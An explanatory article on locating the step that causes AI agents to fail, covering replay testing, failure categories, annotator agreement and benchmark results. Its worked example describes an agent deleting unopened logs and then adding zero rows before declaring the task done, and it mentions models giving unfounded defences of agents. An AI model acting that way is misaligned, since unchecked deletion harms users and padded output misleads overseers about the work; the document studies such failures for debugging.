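The first error is the earliest step the agent got wrong. The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The symptom is the first visible sign that something is wrong. All three can be different steps, as in this attempt at the log-counting task:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
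| 1 | Mistypes the folder's name and gets an error message |
| 2 | Lists the right folder and sees seven logs, two of them compressed |
| 3 | Assumes that the compressed logs are backup copies and deletes them |
| 4–8 | Counts the errors in the five remaining logs, one per step |
| 9 | Writes the counts to a file and prints it, which shows five rows for seven days |
| 10 | Adds two rows of zeros and declares the task done |

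Suppose an agent makes its first error at step 1, the symptom appears at step 9, and step 3 looks decisive. Replay can test whether step 3 caused the failure. A program restores the situation just before a step, carries out either the original action or a corrected one, and lets the agent finish the task ten times from there.

| Step | Corrected action | Successes after the original action | Successes after the corrected action |
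|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type the right name | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 3 | Check the compressed logs with `file` | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 9 | Label each row with its date | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Correcting step 3 raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17. Correcting step 9 doesn't change the success rate, because better labels don't restore the deleted logs. The agent still succeeds once after that correction because it finds another copy by chance. Three attempts fail even after step 3 is corrected, so in practice a decisive error is one whose correction makes success much more likely, without necessarily guaranteeing it.

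The row for step 1 shows why replay needs the original action as a control. The agent doesn't delete the logs every time, so some fresh attempts succeed whether or not it mistypes the name. A developer who corrected the typo, ran the agent once and saw it succeed could wrongly conclude that the typo had caused the original failure.

### When replay is possible

Replay requires a saved copy of the environment at the chosen step, the transcript up to that point, a proposed correction and a reliable verifier. It also takes many runs, because the same input can lead to different outputs. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* lists this variation as one reason agents are hard to debug. Testing all ten steps above would take 200 continuations, so a person or a model usually has to suggest a few likely steps to test first.

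A developer can't replay a failed attempt if the agent sent an email, changed a live website or relied on a person's answer that nobody can obtain again under the same conditions. Replay is also impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model version that made the attempt. In these cases, the developer can only read the transcript or rebuild the situation in a simulation.

Researchers can know which step caused a failure if they plant the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* exactly replays the beginning of a successful attempt, then injects a mistake. This produced 12,326 labelled failures. However, an agent's own mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, because real attempts often contain several errors.

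### How a failure develops

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. The median failed attempt lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at a median of step 16. The paper also identifies "lock-in", the point after which the agent never got back on track, which came at a median of step 12. In half of the failures, at most one step separated the decisive error from lock-in.

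In one attempt, GPT-5 tried to change into a code repository at step 2, but the command silently failed. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, but the agent could probably still have moved the files at step 23. Lock-in therefore describes what the agent went on to do, not what it could still have done.

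An attempt can still succeed after an early error. In 71% of the 610 successful attempts in the same study, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones.

People identified these positions by reading transcripts, so the positions show which steps a careful reader would blame for the failure. Nobody replayed the runs with those steps corrected to test whether the agent would have succeeded.

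### Categories of failure

*AgentRx* derived its failure categories from 115 failed attempts, without fixing a list beforehand. *AgentDebug* organized its categories by the parts of an agent, with headings for memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. Its benchmark has 200 annotated failures, according to the project page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*. Half come from ALFWorld, and the rest from WebShop and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks.

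MAST, a 2025 taxonomy for systems in which several agents work together, covers faults in design, coordination and verification, and it labels whole attempts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST therefore can't be used to test whether a model finds the step that caused a failure.

Zhao and colleagues sorted decisive errors by what triggered them. The examples in the last column apply their categories to the log-counting task.

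| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 30.7% | Assumes that the compressed logs are backup copies |
| Knowledge gap | 24.0% | Does not know any way to search a compressed file |
| Neglected requirement | 14.9% | Prints the counts but never writes them to a file |
| Limited capability | 8.8% | Chooses a sound method but writes a faulty script |
| Blocked by the environment | 8.8% | Cannot install a tool because the server is down |
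| Misread output | 4.4% | Takes zero matches to mean zero errors |
| Ignored signal | 4.1% | Sees five rows for seven days and carries on |
| Premature action | 3.7% | Deletes files without looking inside them |
| Other | 0.6% | – |

In 57.9% of failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. A developer can sometimes check this directly by giving the model the failed operation on its own. In *Aegis* (2025), GPT-4.1 failed at operations on tool output during the task but consistently performed them correctly in isolation. The paper attributes these failures to distracting context rather than a lack of ability. In the log-counting task, a knowledge gap is not the cause if the model can explain separately how to search a compressed file.

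The categories overlap. If an agent deletes two unopened logs because they look like backups, the failure fits both "false premise" and "premature action", and an annotator has to choose one.

### How far people agree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of attempts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. Zhao and colleagues report values from 0.78 to 0.94 for their main labels. But both annotators reviewed the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised their agreement.

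Three experts who worked without a shared draft agreed much less. They annotated 289 attempts by multi-agent systems for a study by In and colleagues, and could mark any number of steps as contributing to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%.

In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has no single cause that everyone would accept. One expert may think the agent should have searched the web first, while another considers it reasonable to start by writing code. This is a serious objection to benchmarks with one correct answer per attempt. The percentages may exaggerate the problem, though, because experts can agree on the decisive error and still disagree about which lesser errors contributed.

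Replay can settle part of such a dispute by showing whether each proposed correction raises the success rate. If corrections at two different steps both work, the definition selects the earlier one by convention, though the later step may be easier to fix.

### How accurately models find the decisive error

The most widely used test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures by multi-agent systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test recent models without any special method. The short attempts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The table shows how often each model named the right agent and the exact step, in percent.

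| Model | Short: agent | Short: step | Long: agent | Long: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 12.7 | 46.4 | 0.0 |

The best model found the exact step in about half of the short attempts and two fifths of the long ones. The percentages imply only 28 long attempts, so the standard error is about 9 points, which is too large to rank the recent models reliably on those attempts.

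One reason for the errors is that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step $i$ a score $S_i$ for how unusual it looks inside a language model. It then adds evidence from later steps:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i.$$

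Here $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention from each of them to step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose step 3 scores 0.4 and step 9 scores 0.8, while $B_3$ is 0.7 and $B_9$ is 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$, the corrected scores are 1.1 for step 3 and 1.0 for step 9, so the method correctly chooses step 3. With a 9B Qwen model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the short attempts in Who&When and 34.5% of the long ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best competing method on the same model.

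*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which of an agent's steps used information from which earlier ones. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, overlooked one of the films when comparing two rankings at step 16, and gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA followed the links back from the total to step 16, where the agent had misused correct information.

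With the open model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When attempts, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole transcript and answered directly. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the right one 71.7% of the time, which may be close enough for a person reading that part of the transcript. But in attempts of 33 to 130 steps, it found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

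DeFA located the error in 80.3% of 300 text-based failures from Who&When Pro, compared with 69.7% for direct prompting. The planted errors therefore seem easier to locate. DeFA correctly named the type of error in only 41.0% of cases.

Smaller models can learn to identify why an agent failed by training on labelled failures. *AgenTracer* creates its labels by replaying attempts with corrections and planting faults. Its 8B model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. The model was trained with GRPO on about 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

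Zheng and colleagues argue that small models' internal activations hold more information about where an attempt failed than their written answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The probe located the decisive error in 47.6% of the short attempts, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. However, the probe learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw. Some of its advantage could come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where decisive errors tend to occur.

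Detecting a failure while the attempt is still running is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial transcripts and judge whether the agent had passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in attempts. Adding the task's main requirements to its prompt raised the share it caught to 28.8%. It seldom gave a warning early enough for the agent to recover.

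### Whether the agent was at fault

A failed attempt may not be the agent's fault. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the environment blocked the agent in 8.8% of failures. The true share is probably higher, because they excluded 1,197 attempts that ended abnormally, mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness. A developer can check the other suspects before blaming the agent:

| Suspect | Check in the log-counting task | Sign of a fault |
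|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Run the tests on a file with the correct counts | The tests reject it |
| Task | Compare the instruction with what the tests require | The tests demand a header row that the instruction never mentions |
| Tools | Repeat the agent's commands by hand in a fresh container | A valid command crashes or times out |
| Agent | Replay the suspected step with a corrected action | Success becomes much more likely |

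A failure can also result from a combination of faults. In GPT-5's attempt, the tool failed to change folders without giving an error message, and the agent did not check which folder it was in. A developer could make the tool report the failure or train the agent to check. Training the agent is more useful if it will later work with tools that the developer doesn't control.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people decide whether failures on a software benchmark came from the agent or from a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unreliable test. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.929), though this question is easier than identifying which of 30 steps was decisive. The researchers' automated system, AutoTriage, can run code and tests before it answers, and it reached a kappa of 0.833 with GPT-5.2 Codex. Weaker models too often attributed failures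 to the task and produced plausible but unfounded defences of the agent.

Under GRPO, a test that rejects every attempt only wastes computation, but an unreliable test discourages correct work. If all eight attempts are correct and the test randomly rejects two, those two each get an advantage of −1.73. An agent that wrongly blames the task for its failures is also a problem if developers let it filter its own training data, because it could discard the failures it most needs to learn from.

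### Whether a diagnosis improves later attempts

In AgentDebug, feedback from diagnoses raised task success across ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop by a relative 26%, the equivalent of going from 50% to 63%. This gain is convincing only if it is larger than the gain from retrying without feedback. In the ten-step example, an agent that retries without feedback succeeds about 30% of the time.

Deng and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They used Trace2Skill, a system that turns past attempts into written instructions for later tasks, and replaced only its failure analysis with DeFA. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across four settings. The largest gain was from 63% to 78%. A 6-point gain on 100 tasks could be chance, but accuracy rose in all four settings.

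How the agent receives the diagnosis also matters. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons about failures lowered performance when they were always in the agent's context, because the agent applied them even when the failure they described was absent. Sentry retrieves a lesson only when it detects a matching failure, and stores a new one only after checking that the agent recovered.

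Advice may also come too late to undo an action. In an ALFWorld task described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent looking for a soap bottle took a spray bottle instead. The system restored the environment to an earlier state but let the agent keep its notes. The agent then skipped the cabinets it had already searched and found the soap bottle on a countertop. An ALFWorld agent can also put an object back itself, so restoring a saved state should help more when an agent can't reverse its action, as with a deletion.

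There is less evidence that diagnoses improve training. AgenTracer and AgentDebug trained models to diagnose failures rather than training agents to avoid them. The closest positive result is PROVER's improvement over GRPO. PROVER relied on replay to check a language model's guesses about which steps mattered.

A model's explanation can be plausible but wrong, and acting on it can waste many steps. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 24% of failed agents noticed a problem after lock-in but mostly tried to repair the wrong cause. These agents took 39% of all steps after lock-in. In and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare models' explanations with the experts', and most models scored between 7 and 8 out of 10. These scores measure how closely an explanation resembles an expert's, not whether the proposed correction would have worked.

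If a developer can replay the failed attempt, they can test an explanation of the failure before storing it or training on it. The agent should succeed more often after the proposed correction than after the original action. It should also succeed more often than after equally long advice about an unrelated step, because any new advice may prompt the agent to work more carefully. If the correction fails this test, the developer has no good reason to teach it to the agent, though the diagnosis may still be right and the correction badly chosen.
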